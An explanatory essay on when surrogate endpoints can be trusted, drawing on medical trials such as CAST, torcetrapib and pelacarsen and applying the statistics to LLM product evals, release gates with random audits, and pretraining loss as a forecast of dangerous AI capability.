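Suppose that past trials give a predicted true effect of −0.05 + 0.5x, with a margin of 0.1 on either side, where x is the effect on the surrogate and positive numbers are improvements.

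| Effect on the surrogate (x) | Predicted true effect | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The lower end of the interval is −0.15 + 0.5x, which is above zero only if x is greater than 0.3, the surrogate threshold effect. A treatment with an effect of 0.2 on the surrogate probably helps patients, but the prediction doesn't rule out harm. If the margin were 0.05, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

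Data from more past trials can narrow the margin of error by locating the regression line more precisely, but individual trials will still scatter around it. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports a related objection from Gail and colleagues that, unless the trial-level R² is 1, some uncertainty about the true effect remains even if a new trial measures the surrogate perfectly. If researchers measure the true endpoint directly, they can in principle make the error as small as they like by enrolling more patients.

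Buyse and colleagues used ten trials with 10,255 patients to study disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival in early colorectal cancer. They calculated that a new treatment would have to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before researchers could predict any benefit for overall survival. This threshold assumes that the effect on disease-free survival is known exactly. In practice, the whole confidence interval for that effect should be beyond the threshold, so an estimated 8% reduction with a wide interval would not be enough.

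### Changes to products built on language models

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, applies these ideas to companies that keep changing their AI products, for instance by rewriting a prompt or swapping the underlying model. The most reliable way to evaluate a change is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares outcomes. An eval, which is an automated test on a stored set of tasks, is cheaper. Each change corresponds to a trial, the eval is the surrogate, and the outcome for users is the true endpoint.

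Developers often validate an eval by checking that it agrees with human graders, or that it ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the eval score will also help users. Even fully meeting the Prentice criteria would not show this, because unit-level surrogacy (surrogacy among users within an experiment) and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. Constructed examples show that each can hold without the other.

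The first case is a hypothetical assistant whose answers affect users only through their length. Customers want detail in some experiments and a quick reply in others. The effects below are on arbitrary scales.

| Experiment | Effect on answer length | Effect of each extra unit of length on satisfaction | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
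| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within every experiment, length accounts for the whole effect on satisfaction, so the fourth Prentice criterion holds exactly. But if the four kinds of experiment are equally common, a change that lengthens answers has a 50% chance of lowering satisfaction, whether it adds one unit or two, so the effect on length doesn't help in deciding what to release.

For the opposite case, suppose several training courses each raise pupils' average marks equally in two exams, one course by two marks and another by five. Apart from the course, a pupil's mark in each exam depends only on luck, independently of the other exam. A course's effect on the first exam then perfectly predicts its effect on the second. But among pupils with the same mark in the first exam, those who took a course still do better on average in the second than those who didn't, so the fourth Prentice criterion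 fails.

### Noise can hide a good surrogate

Companies can only estimate the effects of a change from a limited number of tasks and users. Errors in those estimates make the relationship between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome look weaker than it is, a bias statisticians call attenuation.

Schultzberg gives an example with a true trial-level R² of 0.6. The true eval effects have a variance of 4 across changes, and measurement error adds 1, so 0.8 of the observed variance is real. For the user outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and measurement error adds 0.09, so only half of the observed variance is real. The company would therefore observe an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

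Analysts can use each experiment's standard errors to estimate the noise, subtract it from the observed variances and recalculate R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53.

The correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a company calculates both the eval score and the user outcome from the same sessions, a lucky sample can improve both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98, while the true value was 0.6.

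Evals can also be biased, and a larger sample doesn't reduce bias. Many evals use a language model as the judge, and its error rates may differ between the old and new versions. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a judge that is 3 percentage points less likely to mark a good answer as good when it comes from the new version makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

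Having estimated the relationship, a company can set a rule, which he calls a gate, for what to do with each new change. The gate releases a change if the eval result implies at most a 10% chance that it fails to help users, drops it if there is at most a 10% chance that it helps, and otherwise sends it to an A/B test. The release threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. For an invented customer-support assistant, with all parameters known, the results depend on R² as follows:

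| Trial-level R² | Eval improvement needed for release | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

So even an excellent surrogate leaves more than half of the decisions to a direct test, because most changes have small effects.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. He used one pair of headlines from each of 183 experiments. The eval was a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

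The trial-level R² was only 0.023, even after correction. Noise could not explain the low value, since Schultzberg estimated that 93% of the variation in eval effects and 74% of the variation in click effects was real. Release required an eval improvement of 134 points, but the largest possible improvement was 100, so the gate sent every headline to an A/B test. This is weak evidence against evals in general, because Schultzberg chose an eval that measured something different from clicks, and a clear headline is not necessarily a tempting one. But it shows that a company can measure a surrogate precisely and learn almost nothing about the outcome.

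### The next treatment must resemble the past ones

All of these predictions assume that the new treatment comes from the same population as the past ones. Formally, each treatment's pair of true effects, including the new one's, is an independent draw from one distribution. Schultzberg calls this exchangeability assumption the strongest in his paper. Buyse and colleagues wrote in 2000 that applying past results to a new treatment involves a "leap of faith", which rests mainly on biology.

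The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for can change, as it did in advanced colorectal cancer. According to Buyse and colleagues, the trial-level R² between progression-free and overall survival was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients had few options once their cancer had progressed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. They suggest this may be because more effective treatments became available after progression, which affect overall survival but come too late to affect progression-free survival.

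A review of 66 trials, *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022), nevertheless found progression-free survival a good surrogate overall. It judged the surrogate by the fitted line and the scatter around it instead of by R², so its result does not directly contradict the 0.46. The scatter was smaller within most drug classes than across all of them together. The difference was much larger for tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for progression-free survival. The variance around the line was 0.19 across all trials but 0.03 among trials that combined chemotherapy with drugs targeting one growth receptor.

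Researchers could fit a separate line for each class, but many classes have only a few trials. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) proposes two compromises. The first gives each class its own line but assumes that the slopes and intercepts come from common distributions. This pulls the estimates for small classes towards the average, which is a mistake if a class really is different. The second also estimates from the data how much each class's slope estimate should rely on the other classes. A class with no trials, however, has no data of its own to show that it is different.

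Pooling different classes of change can create a relationship that exists within none of them. Suppose that minor prompt changes lower both the eval score and the user outcome by 3 points on average, while model swaps raise both by 3. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so R² is zero. If the classes are pooled in equal proportions, Schultzberg's formula gives an R² of 0.81. The pooled line distinguishes model swaps from prompt changes but doesn't help predict which prompt changes will improve the user outcome.

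In a less extreme simulation, two classes of change with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02 produced a pooled value of 0.27. When he used the pooled line to release changes from the weaker class, 10.6% of those released failed to help, although the gate was supposed to keep that share to at most 5%. He therefore wants companies to define their classes before they estimate anything. That would be harder for AI training, where it is less obvious what counts as one class of change.

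He describes validating a benchmark by comparing different models as the extreme case of pooling, because those models can differ enormously in ability. A high correlation across them may be weak evidence about the effect of a small change to one of them. The same caution applies to a correlation between loss and capability across models of very different strength.

### Why a gate needs audits once it is in use

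Before a company introduces a gate, it has both an eval result and a user outcome for every past change. Afterwards, it measures user outcomes only for the changes it A/B tests, so harm from changes it releases on the eval alone could go unnoticed.

More data from the remaining A/B tests can't show how often the changes released by the gate fail. Schultzberg proves that any failure rate among them, from 0% to 100%, is consistent with the same data in the tested range. His remedy is to randomly select some of the changes that the gate would release and run A/B tests on them anyway. Random selection makes these audited changes representative of the rest. If staff picked only changes that looked suspicious, the failure rate among them would not be the gate's failure rate.

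He simulated what happens if developers learn to raise the eval score without helping users. From the seventh period onwards, true eval improvements above 2 points led to progressively worse user outcomes. Without audits, 31% of released changes then failed to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%, and a statistical monitor applied to the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. With audits of 40% of releases, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. The company could then go back to testing everything. Harmful releases after the problem began fell from an average of 59 per run to 23.

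The audits need not delay a release, because a company can give the change to most users and keep a randomly chosen minority on the old version for comparison.

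## Which surrogates failed in medicine, and which held up?

Statisticians developed much of this theory because some drugs had improved a trusted measurement but left patients no better off, or had killed them. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the worst case, the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets the formal definitions, including the definition of a principal surrogate.

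Adding one more drug to the invented stroke trial produces the paradox. Drug C lowers blood pressure exactly as well as drugs A and B, but also adds six percentage points to every patient's risk of stroke.

| Group | Strokes among patients with normal pressure | Strokes among patients with high pressure | All strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 900 of 6,000 (15%) | 1,100 of 10,000 (11%) |
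| Drug C | 880 of 8,000 (11%) | 420 of 2,000 (21%) | 1,300 of 10,000 (13%) |

In both groups, patients with normal blood pressure have far fewer strokes, and drug C doubles the number of such patients. A forecast based on blood pressure alone would put the stroke rate on the drug at 7%. The true rate is 13%, which is higher than with no treatment.

### How the sign can reverse

In a 2013 paper on surrogate measures, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proved that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions. One is a direct effect, such as drug C's added stroke risk.

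A surrogate can also fail because of confounding, where a third factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Dialysis patients with a higher haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, tend to live longer. In 1998, Besarab and colleagues published a trial of 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease, in which doctors used a hormone to raise the haematocrit to a normal level in one group and kept it low in the other. The researchers stopped the trial early, with 183 deaths in the normal group and 150 in the low group. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected benefit. Yet within each group, patients with a higher haematocrit were less likely to die. Perhaps the sickest patients respond least to the hormone, so a high haematocrit is a sign of better health but not a cause of it.

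The paradox can also occur when a treatment improves the surrogate in some people but the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure to normal in 3,000 people whose stroke risk does not depend on it, and raises it from normal to high in 1,000 people for whom high pressure adds ten percentage points of stroke risk. The number of people with normal pressure rises by 2,000, but there are 100 more strokes.

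A surrogate can also mislead without pointing in the wrong direction. In a 1996 article, Fleming and DeMets diagrammed how a drug, a surrogate and a disease can be connected. In the ideal diagram, the disease and the drug both affect patients only through the surrogate. They also drew four departures from this ideal.

| Connection | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The disease changes the surrogate, but the surrogate does not cause the harm | The drug improves the surrogate and does nothing for patients |
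| The disease does harm by several routes, and the drug blocks only the one through the surrogate | The benefit is smaller than the surrogate suggests |
| The drug blocks a route that does not involve the surrogate | Researchers miss a real benefit |
| The drug also affects patients in ways unrelated to the disease | Researchers miss side effects, which may outweigh the benefit |

A surrogate can also miss a drug's benefit, though this gets less attention than missing a harm. Fleming and DeMets give the example of chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder in which white blood cells make too little of the superoxide they need to kill bacteria. Researchers hoped that the drug interferon gamma would increase superoxide production. In a trial of 128 patients, the drug cut serious infections by more than half without a measurable rise in superoxide. If the researchers had measured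 only superoxide, they would have rejected the drug.

Buyse and colleagues point out that even when a drug has lethal side effects, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a larger improvement in survival, as long as the toxicity is independent of the surrogate. But if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, improving the surrogate further may not improve survival at all.

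### Heart rhythm drugs

Many heart attack survivors have ventricular premature beats, which are early, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether this stopped their extra beats. The drugs worked for 1,727 patients, whom the investigators then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. By a later count, there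 were 63 deaths on the two drugs and 26 on placebo. Arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in everyone who entered the randomised phase, so the deaths cannot be explained simply by a failure to suppress them. The natural explanation is that the drugs did direct harm, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms, though the investigators could not establish the mechanism. Extra beats may also be mostly a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case suppressing them would have done little good even with a harmless drug.

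Few patients on placebo died, which left little room for benefit. Even if suppressing the beats had prevented all of those deaths, it would have saved only three patients in a hundred, while the drugs caused a net increase of nearly five deaths per hundred. When the true endpoint is rare, even an uncommon side effect can outweigh all the benefit expected from improving the surrogate.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

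HDL, or "good", cholesterol had a strong record as a predictor of heart attacks. People with low levels have more of them, and according to NEJM Clinician, this remains true of patients whose LDL, or "bad", cholesterol is already low because of statins. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%, both of which should have helped them. But the trial ended early, and patients on torcetrapib had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%) than those on the statin alone.

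Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, by 5.4 mmHg. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Neither cholesterol measurement could reveal these effects. ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) describes an analysis in which patients with larger increases in blood pressure had a lower death rate than those with smaller ones, which suggests that blood pressure may not explain the harm. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among torcetrapib patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which is consistent with an effect of aldosterone. Neither comparison is conclusive, because both group patients by something the drug had already changed.

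A side effect would explain the harm, but not why the large rise in HDL failed to offset it. In 2012, dal-OUTCOMES tested the related drug dalcetrapib, which has little effect on blood pressure, in nearly 16,000 patients. The drug raised HDL by about a third but did not reduce the rate of cardiovascular events. This suggests that confounding produces much of the association between HDL and heart disease, and that the two drugs failed for partly different reasons.

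### Fluoride and bone density

Older women with osteoporosis have thin bones that break easily, and low bone mineral density predicts fractures. Fluoride makes bones denser. In a four-year trial, researchers gave 202 women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Both groups also took calcium. Fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% in the femoral neck, a part of the hip that often breaks.

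The women taking fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures in other bones, compared with 24. About a third of the women did not complete the trial, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) combined the available trials and also found that fluoride increased the density of the spine without reducing spinal fractures. Higher doses increased the risk of fractures elsewhere.

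This is also a direct effect, but of a different kind from a disturbed heart rhythm. Bone density tracks strength when the bone has a normal structure. Fluoride added mineral, but the new bone may have been weaker than ordinary bone. Scans still measured the amount of mineral correctly, but a given density no longer indicated the same strength. Trials of bisphosphonates, another class of osteoporosis drug, have found that they increase density and reduce fractures, so researchers had no reason to abandon bone density altogether.

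### A new failure in 2026

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level in the blood depends mostly on a person's genes. The case that it causes heart disease was stronger than the case for HDL, because people who inherit genes for high Lp(a) have more heart disease. Genes are fixed at conception, so diet or illness is much less likely to confound this evidence than to confound an ordinary correlation.

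On 7 November 2026, researchers presented the first large trial of a drug designed to lower Lp(a). The drug, pelacarsen, reduced Lp(a) by an average of 78% but did not change the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). The trial included 8,323 patients, all of whom already had cardiovascular disease (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) reports that the investigators also looked for a benefit in particular groups of patients, such as those with diabetes, and in each type of event, and found essentially no difference.

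Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, told Campbell that he still thinks Lp(a) causes heart disease. He suggested that treatment may come too late in patients with established disease, or may help only those with even higher levels or other uncontrolled risk factors. No trial has tested these possibilities. The genetic studies compare people who have had different Lp(a) levels all their lives, whereas the drug lowered Lp(a) for a few years in patients whose arteries were already diseased. Even good evidence that a surrogate causes an outcome may not show that changing the surrogate now will improve the outcome.

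### Why doctors trust LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

The evidence for LDL includes a long series of trials that counted heart attacks. Ray told Campbell that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease. Statins, for example, reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, while ezetimibe reduces absorption from the gut. Drugs that work so differently are unlikely to all share the same benefit for reasons unrelated to LDL. Ray also said the benefit is predictable, at about 22% fewer cardiovascular events for each 38 mg/dL reduction in LDL.

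In July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved enlicitide before anyone had measured its effect on heart attacks. The pill blocks PCSK9, a protein that interferes with the removal of LDL from the blood, and in two trials with 3,207 adults it lowered LDL by 56% and 59%. For a patient who starts at 100 mg/dL, a 57% reduction is 57 mg/dL, or 1.5 times 38 mg/dL, so compounding Ray's figure gives a predicted risk about 31% lower. Injected antibodies that block the same protein have already reduced cardiovascular events in trials, so the prediction doesn't depend on an untested mechanism.

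The same calculation fails for torcetrapib. If a patient starts with an LDL of 80 mg/dL, the drug's 24.9% reduction is about 20 mg/dL, which predicts 12% fewer events, but Barter and colleagues observed 25% more. Cholesterol changes also failed to predict the effect of hormone therapy. In the HERS trial, published in 1998, 2,763 women with heart disease took either a placebo or oestrogen with a progestin. The hormones lowered LDL by 11% and raised HDL by 10% relative to placebo, but the two groups had almost the same number of heart attacks and coronary deaths.

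Blood pressure has a similar record. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 trials, with more than 600,000 participants in total, and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 27% and of heart failure by 28%. But calcium channel blockers were better than other drugs at preventing stroke and worse at preventing heart failure, while diuretics were better at preventing heart failure.

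These differences can be larger than the effect of blood pressure itself. In the large ALLHAT trial, researchers stopped giving patients doxazosin in 2000 because patients taking it had heart failure at twice the rate of those on a diuretic. Their systolic pressure was about 3 mmHg higher, which would be expected to increase heart failure by about 10%, based on figures from Ettehad and colleagues. So a doctor can be confident that lowering blood pressure generally helps, but can't tell from a reading which of two drugs is better.

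### HIV viral load

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. In 1996, Mellors and colleagues reported on 180 men with HIV. Of the quarter who started with the lowest viral load, 8% developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62% of the quarter who started with the highest. Viral load strongly predicted an individual patient's outcome, but researchers still had to show that lowering it with drugs would keep patients well.

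Hammer and colleagues supplied some of this evidence in 1997, in a trial of 1,156 patients. They compared two older drugs with the same two plus indinavir, which blocks an enzyme HIV needs to reproduce. The three drugs suppressed the virus more effectively, and 6% of patients taking them developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking two.

Early evidence for viral load as a surrogate in HIV trials was mixed. In 2000, the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group analysed 16 trials of older drugs and found that, within trials, each tenfold fall in a patient's viral load was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death. But treatment comparisons with similar differences in viral load could have different effects on AIDS and death, so the group judged short-term changes an imperfect surrogate. Stronger drug combinations later suppressed the virus almost completely, and regulators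 accepted sustained suppression as grounds for full approval. Once effective treatment existed, few patients in a trial developed AIDS, and it would have been unethical to withhold treatment to see more cases.

Viral load has an advantage over most of the other surrogates here because the virus causes the disease. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, is a less direct measure. It was a useful surrogate for drugs that suppress HIV, which raise the count and keep patients healthier, but nearly worthless for interleukin-2, which raises it by stimulating the immune system. In ESPRIT, a trial of 4,111 patients published in 2009, those who received interleukin-2 with HIV drugs had about 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre than those who took HIV drugs alone, but they did not have significantly fewer serious infections or deaths.

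### How often do cancer drugs deliver what the surrogate promised?

The FDA grants regular approval based on surrogates it considers well established, such as LDL, blood pressure and viral load. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, but the company must run a confirmatory trial afterwards. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), this pathway has given patients drugs about three years sooner.

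Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and they are typically granted because tumours shrank or took longer to grow. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 2012 and 2020. Each approval was for one use of a drug, and some drugs had several approvals.

| Status in November 2024 | Approvals | With evidence of longer survival |
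|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 25 |
| Still under accelerated approval | 23 | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 27 |

Randomised trials found no survival benefit for another 30, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 33. The surrogate therefore correctly predicted longer survival in 27 of the 57 cases with a known result (47%). Depending on how the unknown cases turn out, the share across all 90 could be from 30% to 67%.

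These figures may understate how well the surrogates performed. In *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Fleming and Powers describe clinically meaningful endpoints as direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive, so a drug that only relieves symptoms would still count as beneficial. A real effect on survival can also be hard to detect. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming observe that outcomes such as survival often reflect many factors, which reduces the effect researchers can expect from any one treatment. In cancer trials, for example, patients in the comparison group may receive the new drug once their disease worsens.

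The results are similar under the broader standard of clinical benefit. Fortune (2024) reported on a study of 46 cancer drugs with accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, of which 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% to regular approval, partly because it lets companies confirm one surrogate with another. In the same research, 44% of conversions relied on progression-free survival and 40% on overall survival, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

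An unreliable surrogate can still be worth using if some of the drugs approved on the basis of it are very good. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, and more than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit.

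Accelerated approval depends on companies finishing their confirmatory trials. Naci and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearly half of all accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2020 lacked a completed one. Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The Act also requires companies to report their progress about every six months and gives the agency a quicker way to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally expect such a trial to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

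A company that gets regular approval at the start can avoid these obligations, because it doesn't need a confirmatory trial to keep its drug on the market. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, describes researchers' concern that the FDA has been granting more regular approvals for cancer drugs on weaker evidence, including surrogates.

### What the reliable surrogates had in common

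Neither a strong correlation across patients nor a large effect on the surrogate distinguishes the successes from the failures. Extra heartbeats, HDL, bone density and Lp(a) all predicted who would become ill, and each had a plausible biological explanation. Torcetrapib and pelacarsen produced some of the largest changes in a surrogate.

The clearest difference is that researchers had repeatedly lowered LDL and blood pressure with drugs that work through different mechanisms and recorded patients' outcomes. Larger reductions had generally brought larger benefits. No comparable evidence existed for extra heartbeats before CAST or for Lp(a) before pelacarsen. A forecaster who wants to treat pretraining loss like LDL would need a similar record of lowering loss through different training changes and measuring the effects on capability.

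A surrogate is also more reliable when it is close to the cause of the harm. HIV has to multiply to destroy the immune system, so a drug that stops it from multiplying leaves few other ways for the disease to progress. Extra heartbeats and HDL probably reflect other processes that the drugs didn't affect. Closeness is a matter of degree, though, and Lp(a) seemed close enough until the trial showed otherwise.

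Even the best surrogates work only for some treatments. LDL predicts the benefit of statins but did not predict the effect of torcetrapib. CD4 counts predicted the benefit of drugs that suppress HIV but not the effect of interleukin-2. In both failures, the treatment changed the surrogate by a different mechanism from the earlier drugs, and researchers found the problem only because they also counted heart attacks, infections and deaths.

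## What would a valid loss-based forecast have to satisfy?

Doctors trust LDL cholesterol as a stand-in for heart disease risk, but AI developers have no agreed rules for when to trust pretraining loss as a stand-in for dangerous capability. The statistical reasoning below comes from the medical literature. Its application to AI training, including the four uses and the five conditions, is only a proposal.

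### From drug trials to training runs

In the clinical trial analogy, models are the patients, changes to the training recipe are the treatments, and a trial compares models trained with and without one change. Each trial measures the change's effect on loss, which is the surrogate, and its effect on a dangerous capability, which is the true endpoint.

The endpoint needs a precise definition. A cancer trial, for example, might count the patients alive after five years. "Skilled at cyberattack" is much vaguer, because the result depends on the tools a model is given. A usable definition would specify the test, the passing score, the post-training and tools, and the time allowed for improving them.

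Models are easier to study than patients in one respect. A developer can train a small model twice from the same starting parameters, changing only one thing, which comes close to observing the same patient both with and without a drug. But a drug trial may have thousands of patients per group, while a developer may train only one full-size model per recipe, so the developer can't easily tell a small effect from chance.

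The possible treatments differ in whether loss can respond to them at all.

| Change | Example | Can pretraining loss reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | A larger model, or more training text | Yes |
| Other data | More source code or scientific papers | Yes, if the held-out text covers the same subjects |
| New architecture | A different way of connecting the model's parts | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice on tasks after pretraining | No |
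| More computation at use | Longer reasoning before each answer | No |

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, and before any extra computation at use, so it doesn't reflect the effects of either. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 are 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's capability index, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their losses are almost the same.

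### Four uses of a loss forecast

The least demanding use of a loss-based forecast is to predict the capability of a larger model trained with the same recipe. Only the amount of compute changes, so most other factors that could affect the link between loss and capability stay fixed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied a forecast of this kind in *Pretraining Scaling Laws*. They used models trained with less compute to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. They compared predictions based on compute, on the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and on log-likelihoods, which are used to calculate loss.

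A developer may also want to compare recipes, such as two datasets. This requires trial-level surrogacy, meaning that the difference in loss between recipes predicts the difference in dangerous capability. A curve that fits every size of model trained on the first dataset is not evidence about models trained on the second. For example, adding source code to the training data could lower the loss on held-out code without making the model better at biology.

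Comparing developers is even harder, because their training recipes differ in many ways and are mostly secret. Their published losses also use different scales. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

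Setting a limit is the most demanding use of a loss-based forecast. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A developer can still rank two recipes using a link function that overstates both models' abilities by the same amount, but a regulator can't rely on it to choose a limit, because the limit depends on the absolute level of risk at a particular loss. The limit also has to constrain developers who would profit from getting around it.

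If everyone obeys a limit on loss, no one can check whether the models beyond it would have been dangerous. Schultzberg recommended random audits for a similar problem with release gates, but auditing a limit on loss would require training some of the models it forbids.

### Five conditions

The conditions come from writing out what a forecaster does. Let C be the event that the finished model has the dangerous capability, L its loss and R its recipe. Then:

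P(C | R) = the sum over L of P(C | L, R) × P(L | R)

This is always true, and it has the same form as the earlier equation for strokes and blood pressure. Scaling laws provide an estimate of the second factor, the chance that the recipe produces each loss. The first factor is unknown, because nobody has tested a model made with the new recipe. The forecaster replaces it with a link function g(L), fitted to older models:

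forecast = the sum over L of g(L) × P(L | R)

Replacing P(C | L, R) with g(L) is justified under these conditions:

1. **Screening off.** Among models with the same loss, the recipe carries no further information about the capability: P(C | L, R) = P(C | L).
2. **Stability.** A new model with a given loss is as likely to have the capability as an older model with that loss.
3. **Range.** The older models include some with losses like the new model's.
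4. **Same measurement.** Developers measured the old and new losses on the same text, in the same units and by the same procedure.
5. **Errors carried through.** The forecast reflects the uncertainty in both the predicted loss and the fitted curve.

Screening off is Prentice's fourth criterion. Reinforcement learning violates this criterion whenever it adds to the capability, because pretraining loss cannot reflect the addition. A forecaster can instead require only that loss screen off compute, data and architecture among models with the same post-training. That may be realistic, but it requires a separate curve for each kind of post-training, and the forecaster has to know months in advance which kind the developer will use.

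Stability can fail even if a curve fits all the older models. Ivanov estimated that, among open-weight models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rise by 6.9 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Better post-training is a likely cause. A forecaster who had recorded each model's post-training might see this as a failure of screening off, but without those records would see the curve drift over time. Adding the release date to the formula, as Ivanov did, corrects for the drift only as long as it continues at the same rate.

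An invented link function shows why the range matters. Let p be the probability that a model passes a dangerous-capability test:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(100(L − 0.80)))

At the threshold loss of 0.80, the model has a 50% chance of passing. Each further reduction of 0.01 multiplies its odds of passing by about 2.7.

Suppose that every model so far has had a loss of 0.85 or more and has failed the test. A threshold of 0.80 fits these results well, since it implies that even the model with the lowest loss had only a 0.7% chance of passing. A threshold of 0.70 fits them too. But for a new model with a loss of 0.75, the chance of passing is 99.3% if the threshold is 0.80 and 0.7% if it is 0.70. More failures at a loss of 0.85 would do little to show which threshold is right.

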